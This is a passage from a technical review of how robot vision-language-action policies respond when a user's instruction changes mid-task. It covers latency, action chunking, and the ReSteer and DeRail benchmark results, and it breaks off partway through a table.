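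The same experiments show that a command layer can reduce performance. A language model trained on the descriptions but not the trials helped in its training scenes, but in unfamiliar scenes π0.5 did worse with the model's commands than with the original instruction alone. The commands described the task reasonably, but they were not the ones π0.5 responded to best.

To limit this damage, Jeong and colleagues added a predictor ψ. It estimates Δ from the first camera image and the task, and the system uses the language model only if the estimate is above a threshold q̂. They set the threshold with extra scenes in which they already knew whether the new sentences helped, so that

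P(ψ ≥ q̂ | the new sentences would do harm) ≤ α

where α is the error rate they are willing to accept. The guarantee holds if new scenes come from the same distribution as those extra scenes, which is hard to promise for somebody's kitchen. It also doesn't extend to corrections. The predictor makes its estimate once, at the start, so it can't tell whether a sentence will help when the gripper is already closing on the wrong cup. And although the sentences in these experiments change all the time, the task never does.

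### Two levels or one

The main advantage of a separate command layer, as in Hi Robot, is that when a correction fails, an observer can tell which part was responsible. A person can also type a better command, as the expert did in the Hi Robot trials. With a single network that outputs only movement, an observer can't tell whether the network misunderstood a correction or the correction never affected the motion. Researchers can investigate by rerunning the network on the same images with a different sentence, but a user standing next to the robot can't.

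Each hand-over adds a chance of losing part of the correction. A remark such as "a bit more gently" may have no equivalent among the commands that the motion policy understands. In the suitcase example, the text could be rewritten three times before the robot moves. If each rewrite kept 95% of corrections intact and the errors were independent, about 86% would remain intact after all three.

Hi Robot's flat baseline, π0, ignored live feedback, but this doesn't settle whether two levels are better. Part of the problem may be π0's command of language, since it also struggled with phrases like "blue clip" when Google's team trained it on the same robot data as Gemini Robotics. A larger backbone could improve that without a second network. Google could test this by giving Gemini Robotics conversational corrections in the middle of a task, with and without the planner, but its published evaluations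 don't include that comparison.

Both companies now put written steps between the request and the movement. Google's stated reasons for this mostly concern long tasks and making the robot easier to understand, and they would apply equally to a robot that nobody ever interrupted.

The better design probably depends on the remark. A planner adds little to "Put the orange in the bowl", which is already a complete command. "That's not trash" needs interpretation, and a model that reasons in words before it acts is more likely to work out that the bowl should go back on the table. But if the planner waits for the current step to finish before interpreting the remark, the bowl will already be in the bin.

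## Delay between a command and a changed movement

Even if the planner interprets a remark at once, the arm continues its old movement for a while. In a two-level system like Hi Robot, the delay has five parts:

T = T_speech + T_high + T_rest + T_low + T_brake

- T_speech is the time from the end of the user's sentence to a finished transcript.
- T_high is the time the high-level policy takes to turn the transcript into a command. It is zero if the user's words go straight to the motion policy.
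- T_rest is the time the robot spends on the rest of its current action chunk.
- T_low is the time the low-level policy takes to predict a new chunk.
- T_brake is the time the motors need to cancel the arm's speed towards the old target.

If the robot executes K actions from each chunk at f actions per second, T_rest is between 0 and K/f seconds, depending on when the new command arrives. A planner that waits for the current step to finish adds the time left in that step, which can be longer than the other five parts of the delay combined.

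### A worked example

Kim, Finn and Liang (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, adapted the OpenVLA model to predict eight actions at a time in LIBERO. Their version, OpenVLA-OFT, executes all eight before predicting again. Each prediction took 0.112 seconds when the policy also received wrist-camera images and the robot's joint positions.

Suppose this policy moves the arm in a system built like Hi Robot. Shi and colleagues give no times for speech recognition or high-level inference, so the example uses assumed times for both.

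| Part of the delay | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 0.50 s | Assumption |
| High-level inference | 0.30 s | Assumption |
| Rest of the chunk | 0 to 0.40 s | Eight actions, at an assumed 20 a second |
| Low-level inference | 0.112 s | Measurement by Kim and colleagues |
| Braking | 0.10 s | Assumption |
| Total | 1.01 to 1.41 s | Sum |

Assume also that the arm moves at v = 0.25 metres a second until it brakes, and then slows evenly. It travels

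distance = v · (T − T_brake / 2)

which comes to between 24 and 34 centimetres. On a tabletop, that could easily be the whole distance to the wrong object. The unfinished chunk accounts for up to 10 centimetres of it.

This estimate is slightly too high for a robot that pauses while the policy computes, and slightly too low if the command arrives just after a prediction has begun, because that prediction still uses the old command.

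Most of the delay in the example comes from the two language steps, whose times are guesses. The chunk can add much more delay on a physical robot. Kim and colleagues also ran their policy on a two-armed ALOHA robot, which executed 25 actions per chunk at 25 actions a second, so each chunk lasted one second. Predicting the next chunk took another 0.321 seconds, so the low-level policy alone could delay a correction by 1.3 seconds.

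### Control rate and reaction time

Google's technical report on *Gemini Robotics* gives a quarter-second cycle from image to action chunk and an effective control rate of 50 Hz. The model's backbone responds in under 160 milliseconds, down from several seconds before the team optimised it.

The last figure means that the robot performs a new action every 20 milliseconds. The model takes in the instruction less often than 50 times a second, because a single pass through the model lasts as long as about 12 actions. At the arm speed assumed above, the robot would move about 6 centimetres during that pass. Speech recognition and any actions left over from an old chunk would add to that distance.

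Two policies with the same control rate can take very different amounts of time to react to a new instruction. In Kim and colleagues' measurements, the original OpenVLA predicts one action at a time and takes 0.24 seconds for each, while one of their variants generates eight actions together by diffusion and takes 1.9 seconds for each set. Both average 4.2 actions a second, but the variant takes about eight times as long to produce its first action after a new instruction.

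That slower-reacting variant also succeeded in 91.1% of trials on LIBERO's suite of long tasks, compared with 53.7% for the original. A developer who compared only success rates and actions per second would therefore choose the variant.

### Long chunks are smooth and react late

Chunking is popular because it can improve performance. When Kim and colleagues combined eight-action chunks with a faster way of generating them, OpenVLA's average success on LIBERO rose by about 14 percentage points. They also found that executing each chunk in full improved both speed and success. But LIBERO never changes the instruction during an episode, so it doesn't penalize a policy for responding slowly to a new one.

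*Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) distinguishes the length of an action chunk, H, from the execution horizon, s, which is the number of actions the robot executes before it switches to the next chunk. The execution horizon is often about half of H. A large s makes the robot slow to respond to new information, but a small s makes jerky movement more likely because successive chunks may follow different strategies.

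In an illustration by Black and colleagues, an arm is approaching an obstacle. The old chunk of actions goes above it and the new chunk goes below. Either would be equally good on its own, but switching from one to the other requires a very high acceleration. Averaging them (temporal ensembling) softens the switch but produces a path that follows neither plan. When they tested temporal ensembling on a real robot with 100 milliseconds of artificial delay, the arm oscillated so strongly that it triggered the robot's protective stop.

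A changed instruction is meant to make the new action chunk differ from the old one. If the old chunk moves the robot toward an apple and the new one toward an orange, their average may move it toward the empty table between them.

The robot can also pause at the end of each chunk while the policy computes the next one. That avoids the jump, but the pauses slow the robot down and make its motion unlike the demonstrations it learned from.

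### Real-time chunking

Black and colleagues' own solution, real-time chunking, predicts the next chunk while the arm is still executing the current one. By the time the prediction is ready, the arm will have performed a further d actions from the old chunk, where

d = ⌊δ / Δt⌋

δ is the time the prediction takes and Δt is the time per action. They tested the method on π0.5, which predicts 50 actions at a time and performs them at 50 a second. Their software began a new prediction every 25 actions, and d was about six. If i numbers the actions in the new chunk from 0, the method treats them in three groups:

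- Actions 0 to 5 keep their old values, because the arm will perform them before the new chunk is ready.
- Actions 6 to 24 can change, but the software pulls them towards the corresponding actions in the old chunk.
- Actions 25 to 49 lie beyond the end of the old chunk, so the policy generates them afresh.

The strength of the pull on the middle group is

W_i = c_i · (e^(c_i) − 1) / (e − 1), with c_i = (H − s − i) / (H − s − d + 1)

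With these settings, W is about 0.88 for action 6, 0.19 for action 15 and almost zero for action 24. π0.5 generates a chunk in five steps. At each step, the software estimates the finished chunk, compares it with the old one and nudges it toward the old one in proportion to W, rather than taking a weighted average of the two plans. The extra calculation raises the model's computing time from 76 to 97 milliseconds.

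In 480 real-robot trials of tasks such as striking a match and folding laundry, the method finished more work per unit of time than pausing between chunks did. Adding 200 milliseconds of delay did not slow it down.

None of these trials changed the instruction, but the delay can be estimated from the algorithm and its settings. If a new instruction arrives just after a prediction has begun, the next prediction starts half a second later and takes about 0.12 seconds, so the movement first changes roughly 0.62 seconds after the instruction. The software then keeps pulling the arm towards the old plan, with decreasing strength, until about one second after the instruction.

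The same policy with pauses between chunks would take up to about 0.68 seconds to produce its first changed movement, but the old chunk would not influence that movement. Real-time chunking might therefore start to change course slightly sooner but finish later. How much later depends on how strongly the policy weights the new movement over the old one, and only an experiment could determine the difference.

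Black and colleagues added the gradual pull because, without it, a new chunk could still switch strategies. After a correction, the user wants the policy to switch strategies, so a developer could set W to zero beyond the first d actions whenever the instruction changes and keep the gradual pull the rest of the time.

The review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) is more optimistic. It equates the reaction time under real-time chunking with the time needed to compute one chunk, typically 50 to 70 milliseconds for π0, compared with 1,000 milliseconds to execute a full chunk of 50 actions. That would hold only if a prediction began when the instruction arrived. In Black and colleagues' trials, predictions began half a second apart, and each took about 109 milliseconds on a stationary robot and 139 on a mobile one, including network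 delay and image processing.

### Moving the work into training

Later versions avoid the extra computation by training the policy to handle the delay. In *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking*, Black, Ren and colleagues (2025) give the network the first d actions of a recorded chunk and train it to predict the rest. They choose d at random between 0 and 10 so that the policy can handle delays of up to 200 milliseconds. At run time, the network receives the actions the arm is about to perform and continues from them. A full prediction took 108 milliseconds on average, compared with 135 for the original method, and the two methods performed about equally well at building boxes and making espresso.

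This version has no gradual pull toward the old plan after the first d actions. Black and colleagues consider this a loss of flexibility, but it could help with a new instruction because the policy no longer has to stay close to the rest of the old plan.

The training data may make the policy less responsive to a mid-task correction. The first d actions and their continuation come from the same recording, made under a single instruction, so the network learns to continue towards the apple when a movement starts that way. If the user then asks for the orange, the inputs contain the new sentence alongside several actions from the old task. Most VLAs have no such record of the old task in their inputs. The espresso and box trials don't test whether the new sentence or the earlier actions have more influence on the movement.

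*Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) also adapts the policy during training and reports no added computing time when the robot runs. Its method can be combined with corrections at run time. *FluxVLA Engine* (2026), a software platform for VLAs, offers both of the earlier approaches but uses only one for each prediction. Choosing between them for speed or smoothness also determines how much of the old plan carries over after a correction.

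### Discarding the old chunk

The simplest remedy is to delete the unexecuted actions and rerun the policy as soon as the instruction changes, which sets T_rest to zero. In the worked example, the longest delay falls from 1.41 to 1.01 seconds, and the longest distance from 34 to 24 centimetres. For the ALOHA robot, with its one-second chunks, the delay could fall by a full second.

If the robot discards its old actions when the instruction changes, the arm either holds still while the policy computes or jolts as it jumps to a new path. This is easier to accept than a pause or jolt at every chunk boundary, because it happens only when the user changes the instruction. The approach suits an arm that can hold its position. A robot that is walking or pouring coffee can't safely freeze, so its software would have to keep executing a few of the old actions until the new ones are ready.

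Discarding the chunk also doesn't shorten the time before the new command reaches the low-level policy. In the example, the robot continues the old task for 0.8 seconds while the system transcribes and interprets the remark, which is long enough to execute two complete chunks. The software could pause the arm as soon as it detects speech, but then the robot would also stop for every unrelated conversation in the room. A safety-rated stop circuit bypasses the language steps and the policy, but it can't redirect the robot, only halt it.

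The experiments in *DeRail* remove most of these sources of delay. When the instruction changes, the software discards the rest of the old chunk and clears any context stored from earlier steps. The policy receives the new instruction as text, without speech recognition or high-level inference first. The policies still failed often, and generally more often when the switch came later, so delay explains only part of the problem.

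## How often a changed instruction succeeds

Two studies, *ReSteer* and *DeRail*, measure how often a policy completes a new task when the instruction changes partway through the old one. Chen and colleagues released *ReSteer* in March 2026 and presented the final version at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference in July. *DeRail* followed later in the year. Both rely mainly on simulation, which lets researchers change the instruction at an exact step and repeat the run thousands of times.

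### Steerable states and the coverage ratio

Steerability, as defined earlier, applies to a single state. To describe a whole policy, Chen and colleagues take two tasks, i and j, and count states. S_i is the set of states from which the policy completes task i with a probability of at least the threshold α when its instruction is i, and S_j is the same set for task j. The steerability coverage ratio is

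SCR(i, j) = |states from which the policy can switch either way| / |S_i ∪ S_j|

Suppose the policy can do at least one of two tasks, "put the bowl on the stove" and "open the drawer", from 100 states. If it can switch in both directions from 20 of them, the ratio is 0.2.

Taken literally, the definitions make a switch no different from a fresh start. A state is steerable from i to j if and only if it belongs to S_i and the policy can complete j from there under instruction j. The second condition defines S_j, so the steerable states are the overlap between S_i and S_j. But Chen and colleagues report many states in which both tasks are feasible and switching still fails. By their own formulas, this could happen only if something besides the current state, such as a stored trace of the old instruction, influenced the policy.

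Most VLAs keep no such trace, so receiving "open the drawer" when the arm is halfway to the bowl is the same problem for them as starting a trial with the arm in that position.

This makes failures harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues' requirement that the policy already be good at each task covers only states that occur in that task's own demonstrations. A policy can meet it and still be unable to reach the drawer from above the bowl, because no demonstration of opening the drawer passes through that position. A failed switch can therefore mean either that the new instruction had no effect on the arm or that the arm moved toward the right object but failed to complete the task.

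### ReSteer's test and scores

To test a policy, the researchers let it begin one task, switch the instruction at a sampled step to each of the other tasks in turn, and check whether it completes the new one. Their settings sample every fifth step up to step 100. They run each combination ten times, because the policy's output is partly random. With the ten tasks of LIBERO-Goal, one policy needs about

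10 source tasks × 9 target tasks × 20 steps × 10 repeats = 18,000 runs

The steerability score is the share of runs in which the policy completes the new task. OpenVLA-OFT scored 0.252, MolmoAct (another open VLA) 0.295 and π0.5 0.403. All three complete more than 90% of the same tasks when given the instruction from the start.

These scores are average success rates, not coverage ratios, which can differ a lot from them. If a policy succeeded 40% of the time from every state and the threshold α were 0.5, its score would be 0.40, but its coverage ratio would be undefined because no state would meet the threshold for either task. Chen and colleagues use the ratio to explain what they want to improve, but they compare policies by average success rate.

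Switching was feasible only early in a run, and success fell substantially as the old task progressed. Success also depended on the pair of tasks. Switches succeed more often between tasks that begin with much the same movement, such as putting the bowl on the plate and putting the bowl on the stove. In one run with an unrelated pair, the instruction changed at step 17 from putting the bowl on the stove to putting the wine bottle on the cabinet, but the policy carried on with the bowl to the end.

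A smaller check used three tasks from another LIBERO suite, LIBERO-Object. The baseline policy completed 90.3% of single tasks and 25.8% of switches, so the problem isn't limited to the ten tasks in LIBERO-Goal.

### DeRail's two protocols

*DeRail* reports success separately for each switching time and covers five policies. OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0.5 are VLAs, while Fast-WAM and LingBot-VA are world-action models.

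The first protocol, LIBERO-Goal-Switch, changes the instruction mid-task, as a user would. Every run starts from the same arrangement of objects. The policy acts on the source instruction for 10, 15, 20 or 25 steps, and then the target instruction replaces it. The policy has 300 more steps to complete the target task. Ten tasks give 90 ordered pairs of source and target. Each policy attempts every pair once at each of the four switching times, for 360 runs.

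This is realistic, but it means that each policy faces a slightly different test. A faster policy will be closer to the wrong object by step 20, so switching will be harder.

The second protocol, CALVIN-Custom-Switch, removes that difference. The scene has a red block, a pink block, a blue block and a button, with one task for each. A script begins one of these tasks, the source task, by moving the simulated arm part of the way towards its object, and then saves the state. The policy starts from that state and receives only the target instruction, such as "lift the blue block", with 180 steps to carry it out. Combining 20 object arrangements, four source tasks and three possible targets per source task gives 240 runs for each of three ranges of progress. Each range, such as 9 to 15, refers to positions on a 30-step reference path to the object.

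In this protocol, the policy never receives the source instruction, so nothing changes in its inputs. This is still a fair way to study changed instructions when the policy has no memory, for the reason given above. It also rules out the explanation that the policy is still following an earlier instruction, since it never received one.

### Success by switching time

The table shows the percentage of LIBERO-Goal-Switch runs in which each policy completed the target task unaided. The first column shows scores on LIBERO-Goal, which has no switch. *DeRail* takes these scores from earlier papers and released checkpoints.

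| Policy | No switch | Step 10 | Step 15 | Step 20 | Step 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.9 | 41.1 | 22.2 | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| π0 | 95.8 | 72.2 | 32.2 | 30.0 | 13.3 |
| π0.5 | 98.0 | 90.0 | 73.3 | 52.2 | 34.4 |
| Fast-WAM | 97.0 | 82.2 | 56.7 | 33.3 | 20.0 |
| LingBot-VA | 97.2 | 94.4 | 82.2 | 67.8 | 58.9 |

The policies' ordinary scores lie within about two points of each other and don't predict which policy will handle a changed instruction well. At step 25, LingBot-VA succeeds almost five times as often as OpenVLA-OFT. Model type doesn't predict this either, since one world-action model does better than π0.5 and the other does worse.

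Each figure comes from 90 runs, so small differences mean little. When the researchers repeated the step-25 test of π0.5 with five different random seeds, the success rate ranged from 27.8% to 36.7%. The shared starting arrangement seems to matter less. π0 averaged 36.9% over the four switching times with the shared arrangement and 35.0% when each pair of tasks had its own.

π0.5 was also tested with later switches. It succeeded 27.8% of the time when the instruction changed at step 30, 28.9% at step 40 and 17.8% at step 60, so most of the drop in success occurs by step 25.

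Step 25 comes very early, 1.25 seconds after the arm starts moving, because the simulated robot takes 20 steps a second. If a user starts objecting as soon as the arm moves and takes one second to speak, the new instruction would reach the policy around step 36, given the 0.8 seconds assumed earlier for transcribing and interpreting a remark. The figures for steps 10 and 15 are therefore for corrections that almost no user could make at this speed, though a slower robot would leave more time.

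On CALVIN-Custom-Switch the results are much worse:

| Policy | 9 to 15 | 15 to 21 | 21 to 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 11.3 | 5.4 | 0.0 |
| π0 | 22.1 | 6.7 | 0.0 |
| π0.5 | 23.3 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| Fast-WAM | 16.7 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| LingBot-VA | 25.0 | 9.6 | 0.0 |

In the last range, the five policies together completed the target task in two of 1,200 runs. Step numbers are not directly comparable between the two benchmarks, because step 15 in CALVIN-Custom-Switch is halfway along the reference path to the block or button, whereas the LIBERO tasks are longer and have no common reference path.

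The saved states might be an unfair test if the script put the arm in positions that a policy would never reach by itself. *DeRail* also ran the CALVIN tasks more realistically, with the policy first acting on the source instruction, and reported how many of the failures ended in a different task. Calculating from those percentages, π0.5 succeeded in about 65% of switches between steps 3 and 9, 15% between 9 and 15, 6% between 15 and 21, and almost none after that. From the saved states, the success rates for the last three ranges were 23.3%, 5.8% and 0.8%. The results are close enough to suggest that the arm's position causes most of the failures, whether or not the policy was ever given the old instruction.

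The fixed layout accounts for some of the difficulty. In the standard version, each block stays close to its usual place. When the researchers scattered the blocks over the whole table in both training and testing, π0.5's success in the three ranges rose to 44.6%, 22.5% and 6.3%. The policies also trained on twice as many demonstrations for the scattered version, so the change in layout may not explain the whole gain. OpenVLA-OFT stayed below 2%.

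### What a failed switch looks like

A run that ends without the target task complete can go wrong in at least three ways.

- The robot completes another task. Told to turn on the stove after it has started towards the bowl, it puts the bowl on the cabinet.
- It drifts. The arm moves partly towards the stove and partly towards the bowl, and accomplishes neither.
- It gets stuck. Chen and colleagues saw this on a physical robot, along with cases in which it simply continued the old task.

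*DeRail* groups the first two as trajectory hijacking, which it uses for any pull towards a task that nobody currently wants, even if the robot wasn't doing that task before.

Only the first kind is easy to count, and the researchers counted it in the realistic CALVIN runs, 960 for each policy. OpenVLA-OFT completed another task in 17.5% of its failures, π0 in 17.0% and π0.5 in 14.6%. The shares were 3.1% for LingBot-VA and 1.3% for Fast-WAM. For π0, the share rose from zero for the earliest switches to 31.4% for the latest.

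These are the clearest cases of an instruction having too little effect, since a robot that lifts the red block when the instruction says blue is able to lift blocks. But they are a minority of failures for every policy, and they hardly occur for the two world-action models. The other failures are an unknown mix of drifting, getting stuck and ordinary clumsiness from an unfamiliar position. *DeRail* reasonably argues, with examples of individual runs, that a low count doesn't rule out hijacking, because drift can spoil a run without the robot completing anything. A count of how often the arm at least set off towards the right object would be more informative, and the researchers could get it from the recorded gripper positions.

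The successes also vary in quality, but a clumsy switch counts the same as a clean one. In one LIBERO run, π0.5 had to switch from pushing a plate to putting the cream cheese in the bowl. It missed the cheese on the first attempt, then approached again and got it. In another, it pushed the plate from such a bad angle that one side lifted off the table.

The scoring is also lenient about time. In LIBERO-Goal-Switch, the robot passes if the target task is complete at the end of the 300 steps, or 15 seconds, that follow a switch. A robot that first finished moving the bowl and then turned on the stove would pass, even if the user had changed the instruction because the bowl was not supposed to move.

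Chen and colleagues point out that some switches are unsafe when they arrive, for instance when obeying would mean dropping an object over something fragile. They suggest that a future policy might wait or ask the user instead. Their test would give the policy no credit for asking, so a careful designer might not want a perfect score.

### Why the two sets of scores don't line up

π0.5 has a score of 0.403 in one study and success rates from 90.0% down to 0.8% in the other. The most important reason is timing. Chen and colleagues average over switches from the start of a run up to step 100, while *DeRail* reports single moments, most of them in the first 25 steps. ReSteer repeats every combination ten times and *DeRail* runs each one once. Chen and colleagues also don't say whether their test discards the rest of the old action chunk, as *DeRail*'s does. Only OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 appear in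 both.

The *DeRail* results for π0.5 on LIBERO-Goal can be roughly converted into an average to compare with ReSteer's 40%. Linear interpolation between the figures from no switch to step 60, assuming that success stays at 17.8% from there to step 100, gives about 36%. Because the last 40 steps are guesswork, this suggests only that the studies don't contradict each other. π0.5 also scores well above OpenVLA-OFT in both.

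Each number is π0.5's success rate after a changed instruction for a particular switching time and set of tasks, and should be quoted with both.

### How far the results reach

Apart from small trials on physical arms, these results all come from two simulators, with ten tasks in one main scene and four in the other. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they studied steering in a single test scene and that such testing is expensive to repeat on real robots. A kitchen contains far more objects than either simulation, which could make switching harder because the arm would have more possible tasks. It could also make switching easier, because the training data would have to be more varied.

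The training sets were small too. The policies in CALVIN-Custom-Switch learned their four tasks from 200 scripted demonstrations, 50 per task, none of which contained a switch. The results therefore apply to large pretrained models fine-tuned on a narrow set of movements. A policy trained on thousands of hours of varied recordings may switch better. ReSteer and *DeRail* give some reason to expect this, since scattering the blocks helped most policies and similar tasks were easier to switch between, but neither paper tests it.

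All the policies are open models that outside researchers can run. Neither study includes Gemini Robotics, so the results neither support nor refute Google's claim that users could redirect it at any point.

The new instructions were also easy to understand. Each was a complete typed sentence that the policy had seen in training, such as "press the button", rather than a vague correction like "no, the other one". In a system that takes spoken remarks, transcription and interpretation errors would add to these failure rates, unless the component that interprets the remarks can also detect that the arm is going the wrong way and intervene.

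## Why a policy keeps doing what it was doing

Sometimes the arm still heads for the old object even though a new instruction reached the policy promptly and in familiar words. The most likely cause is that each recording in the training data has a single instruction, so once a task is under way, the camera images are usually enough to predict what the human did next.

### What the recordings leave undetermined

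Suppose the training data contains recordings of people picking up either a red block or a blue one. Each recording starts with the arm in its rest position, and the images don't show which block the human will choose, so the network needs the instruction to predict the first movement. A second later, in the red-block recordings, the gripper is just above the red block. In every recording that passes through this position, the instruction is "pick up the red block" and the human goes on to close the gripper, so the network can predict the action from the image alone.

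Imitation learning scores the network only on how well it reproduces the recorded actions. No recording shows the robot above the red block with the instruction "blue", so a network that would turn back when the instruction changed scores the same as one that would carry on. Training therefore doesn't determine which of the two the network will do. Chen and colleagues argue that networks tend to rely on the image instead of the instruction, a case of shortcut learning, in which a network uses a cue that is sufficient in the training data but fails elsewhere.

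They also tested whether the camera images reveal the task. They trained a linear classifier to identify which of ten tasks the robot was doing from the policy's internal representation of the images, without the instruction. The tasks came from LIBERO-Object, a suite in which the robot picks up different objects. The classifier was right 95.8% of the time on about 100 test samples, but the scenes in this suite differ from task to task, which makes the tasks easier to tell apart. A second test removed that clue by comparing two runs that began with the same arrangement but had different instructions. The classifier could tell these runs apart only after the grasp, because by then the arm and the objects had moved in ways that depended on the instruction.

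*DeRail* calls the resulting tendency to continue whatever behaviour the current scene suggests a trajectory prior.

### Measuring how much the words matter

Chen and colleagues measure the influence of the instruction in a particular state with conditional mutual information, or CMI:

I(A; L | S = s) = H(A | S = s) − H(A | S = s, L)

Here s is the state, A is the action, L is the instruction and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is the uncertainty about the policy's next action when the instruction is unknown, and the second is the uncertainty that remains when the instruction is known. If the instruction doesn't affect the action, the two terms are equal and the CMI is zero.

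Suppose the arm can only go to the red block or the blue block, and the two instructions are equally likely. In one state, the policy goes to the red block with probability 0.9 when the instruction is "red" and 0.8 when it is "blue". Knowing the instruction reduces the uncertainty about which block the arm goes to from about 0.6098 bits to 0.5955, so the CMI is about 0.014 bits. In another state, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. The uncertainty then falls from 1 bit to about 0.469, so the CMI is about 0.53 bits. The CMI can be at most 1 bit here, the information needed to choose between two equally likely options.

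In the first state, the policy acts correctly nine times out of ten when the instruction is "red", so a test that used only that instruction would not reveal the problem.

To estimate the CMI, Chen and colleagues hold the state fixed, sample 32 action chunks from the policy for each instruction, and infer the entropies from how widely the actions spread. This doesn't require the robot to finish any task.

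They also connect the CMI to the steerability coverage ratio, the share of states from which a policy can switch between two tasks in either direction. When there are two equally likely instructions, the CMI satisfies

I ≥ ½ · TV²

where TV is the total variation distance between the two action distributions, and I is in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). In the example, TV is just the difference between the two probabilities of going to the red block, so it is 0.1 in the first state and 0.8 in the second. Chen and colleagues assume that a policy can switch tasks from a state only if TV is at least some minimum ε. Every steerable state must then have a CMI of at least τ = ε²/2, which gives

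SCR(i, j) ≤ P(I ≥ τ)

The coverage ratio can't exceed the share of states in which the CMI reaches τ. If ε is 0.5, τ is about 0.18 bits, so the first state in the example is too insensitive to the instruction to count as steerable, but the second might qualify.

The assumption about ε is sensible for the two blocks, but it fails when two tasks begin with the same movement, such as putting the bowl on the plate and putting it on the stove. A policy reaching for the bowl should act much the same under either instruction, so the CMI would be close to zero even though switching is easy. A low CMI is therefore a warning sign only in states where the two tasks require different next movements.

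Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a high CMI can also mislead. The instruction may change the action without making it correct, for example if the arm goes to the cup when the user asks for the plate, and vice versa.

Even so, CMI tracks the results of full switching trials fairly well. Across several kinds of model and training data, its correlation with the steerability score was r = 0.74, which means it accounts for about 55% of the variation in the scores. Some of the rest of the variation presumably comes from policies that move towards the right object but fail to pick it up. Among versions of π0.5, the correlation was above 0.9.

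In a simulated run where a robot put a wine bottle on a cabinet, CMI was lowest in the middle, while the arm was reaching or carrying, and higher while the robot handled or placed an object. On a physical robot, Chen and colleagues describe low values around when the robot approached an object, grasped it and was about to place it. The two results match for reaching but not for grasping, so when CMI is low probably depends on the task.

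### Taking away the words or the images

*DeRail* tests the influence of each input more directly, by replacing it while the policy runs. In one condition, the instruction is "remain still" from the start of the episode. In another, the instruction is correct but every camera image is a uniform grey-brown. An episode counts as a success if the robot completes the original task. The table shows the percentage of successful episodes, averaged over four LIBERO suites, and lists the "remain still" result for LIBERO-Goal separately. Each policy ran 500 episodes per suite in each altered condition.

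| Policy | Normal inputs | "Remain still" | "Remain still", LIBERO-Goal only | Blank images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 60.3 | 9.2 | 0.0 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 19.3 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| π0.5 | 96.9 | 55.6 | 12.8 | 1.9 |
| Fast-WAM | 97.6 | 46.0 | 4.2 | 0.0 |
| LingBot-VA | 98.5 | 58.7 | 9.8 | 0.1 |

The policies still complete between 19% and 60% of the original tasks without any instruction to do so. The robot acts purposefully more often than these figures show, because in some episodes it carries out a different task.

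LIBERO-Goal is the exception, with success rates between 1.6% and 12.8%. Its ten tasks share one scene, so the first image doesn't identify the task, whereas in the other three suites the objects or their arrangement often do. The low rates show that the instruction matters a great deal at the start of a LIBERO-Goal episode, but they don't show that the arm stayed still.

The instruction matters much less once the arm has started moving. *DeRail* also let OpenVLA-OFT begin three of the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks normally, then changed the instruction to "remain still" after 25 steps. The robot still completed the original task in 90% to 100% of trials, compared with 9.2% across the whole suite when the instruction was "remain still" from the start. Three tasks are a small sample, but the gap is far too large for that to explain it. The scene and the new wording are the same in both tests, and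 the main difference is that the arm had already moved towards an object when the instruction changed.

"Remain still" is not one of the LIBERO instructions, so using it is more like removing the instruction than giving a command the policy has learned. Training a policy on the phrase did not make it stop reliably either. Without that training, a policy seems to respond to a request to stop much as it does to a random sentence. In a separate experiment in *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) replaced the instruction with a random sentence and got nearly the same results for the same models. π0.5 completed 64.9% of the LIBERO-Object tasks with a random sentence and 66.6% with "remain still". For Fast-WAM, the figures were 87.0% and 86.6%. On LIBERO-Goal, both policies fell to similarly low rates in the two experiments.

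The results with blank images are harder to interpret. A robot needs to see a bowl to grasp it, even if the instruction alone determines which object it reaches for, so a collapse in success doesn't show that images determine the choice of task. *DeRail* points out that objects in LIBERO hardly move between episodes, so a policy could in principle complete tasks using memorised positions, but none of the five policies did. π0 and π0.5 succeeded a few times, but only because the arm kept drifting in one direction and happened to turn the stove's knob.

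A more informative experiment removed only parts of the image. OpenVLA-OFT was reaching for a bowl to put it on a plate when the instruction changed to "remain still". With normal images, the robot lifted the bowl in 20 of 20 trials. When the researchers hid everything but the robot and the bowl, even the plate, it still lifted the bowl in 17 of 20. It never did when they froze both cameras at their first image, so that the policy could no longer see how close the gripper was, or when they hid the robot from the main camera and froze the wrist camera.

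Freezing the cameras also removes the feedback the policy needs to aim, so the last two results have more than one explanation. But the 17 successes show that most of the scene is unnecessary, since a gripper near a bowl is enough to trigger a grasp.

The starting position also matters. When the arm started 5 or 10 centimetres above its usual resting pose and was again told to "remain still", it never lifted the bowl. In all 40 of these trials, it ended up closest to the recorded path for turning on the stove.

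Besides images, π0 gets this information in these tests from numbers for the gripper's position, its orientation and how far it is open. Freezing those numbers at their initial values reduced π0's average success to 7.9%, although Fast-WAM still averaged 86.6%.

### Where the instruction loses its effect

Attention weights, which determine how much each part of the input contributes to a new internal representation, give one view of what happens inside the network. *DeRail* examined the weights that OpenVLA-OFT's action positions give to patches of the camera images in the last layer of its language backbone. It changed the instruction while keeping the images the same, and again used total variation distance to measure how far the weights shifted.

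At the start of an episode, changing the instruction shifted the policy's attention by an average of 0.156 in the main camera view and 0.162 in the wrist view. At step 24, the shifts were 0.084 and 0.074, or 46% and 55% smaller. The decline appeared in all 12 task pairs, though the pairs came from only one run of each of four tasks. In two examples with cream cheese and a wine bottle, much of the attention stayed on the gripper and the original object after the instruction changed to name the other object.

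Attention doesn't show what causes a movement, since later parts of the network may not use what an earlier part attends to. *DeRail* therefore also traced the instruction through π0.5's language backbone and then through the ten steps in which its action expert refines noise into a movement. The researchers took two moments from one run in which the robot was going for a wine bottle. At step 10 the gripper was still approaching, and at step 25 it was close. At each moment they gave the policy four different instructions, with the same images, robot state and starting noise, and compared the resulting internal vectors.

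Their measure D is the typical difference between two instructions' vectors, divided by the vectors' typical size and averaged over all six pairs of instructions. D is zero if changing the instruction doesn't change the vectors.

| Where in π0.5 | D at step 10 | D at step 25 | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
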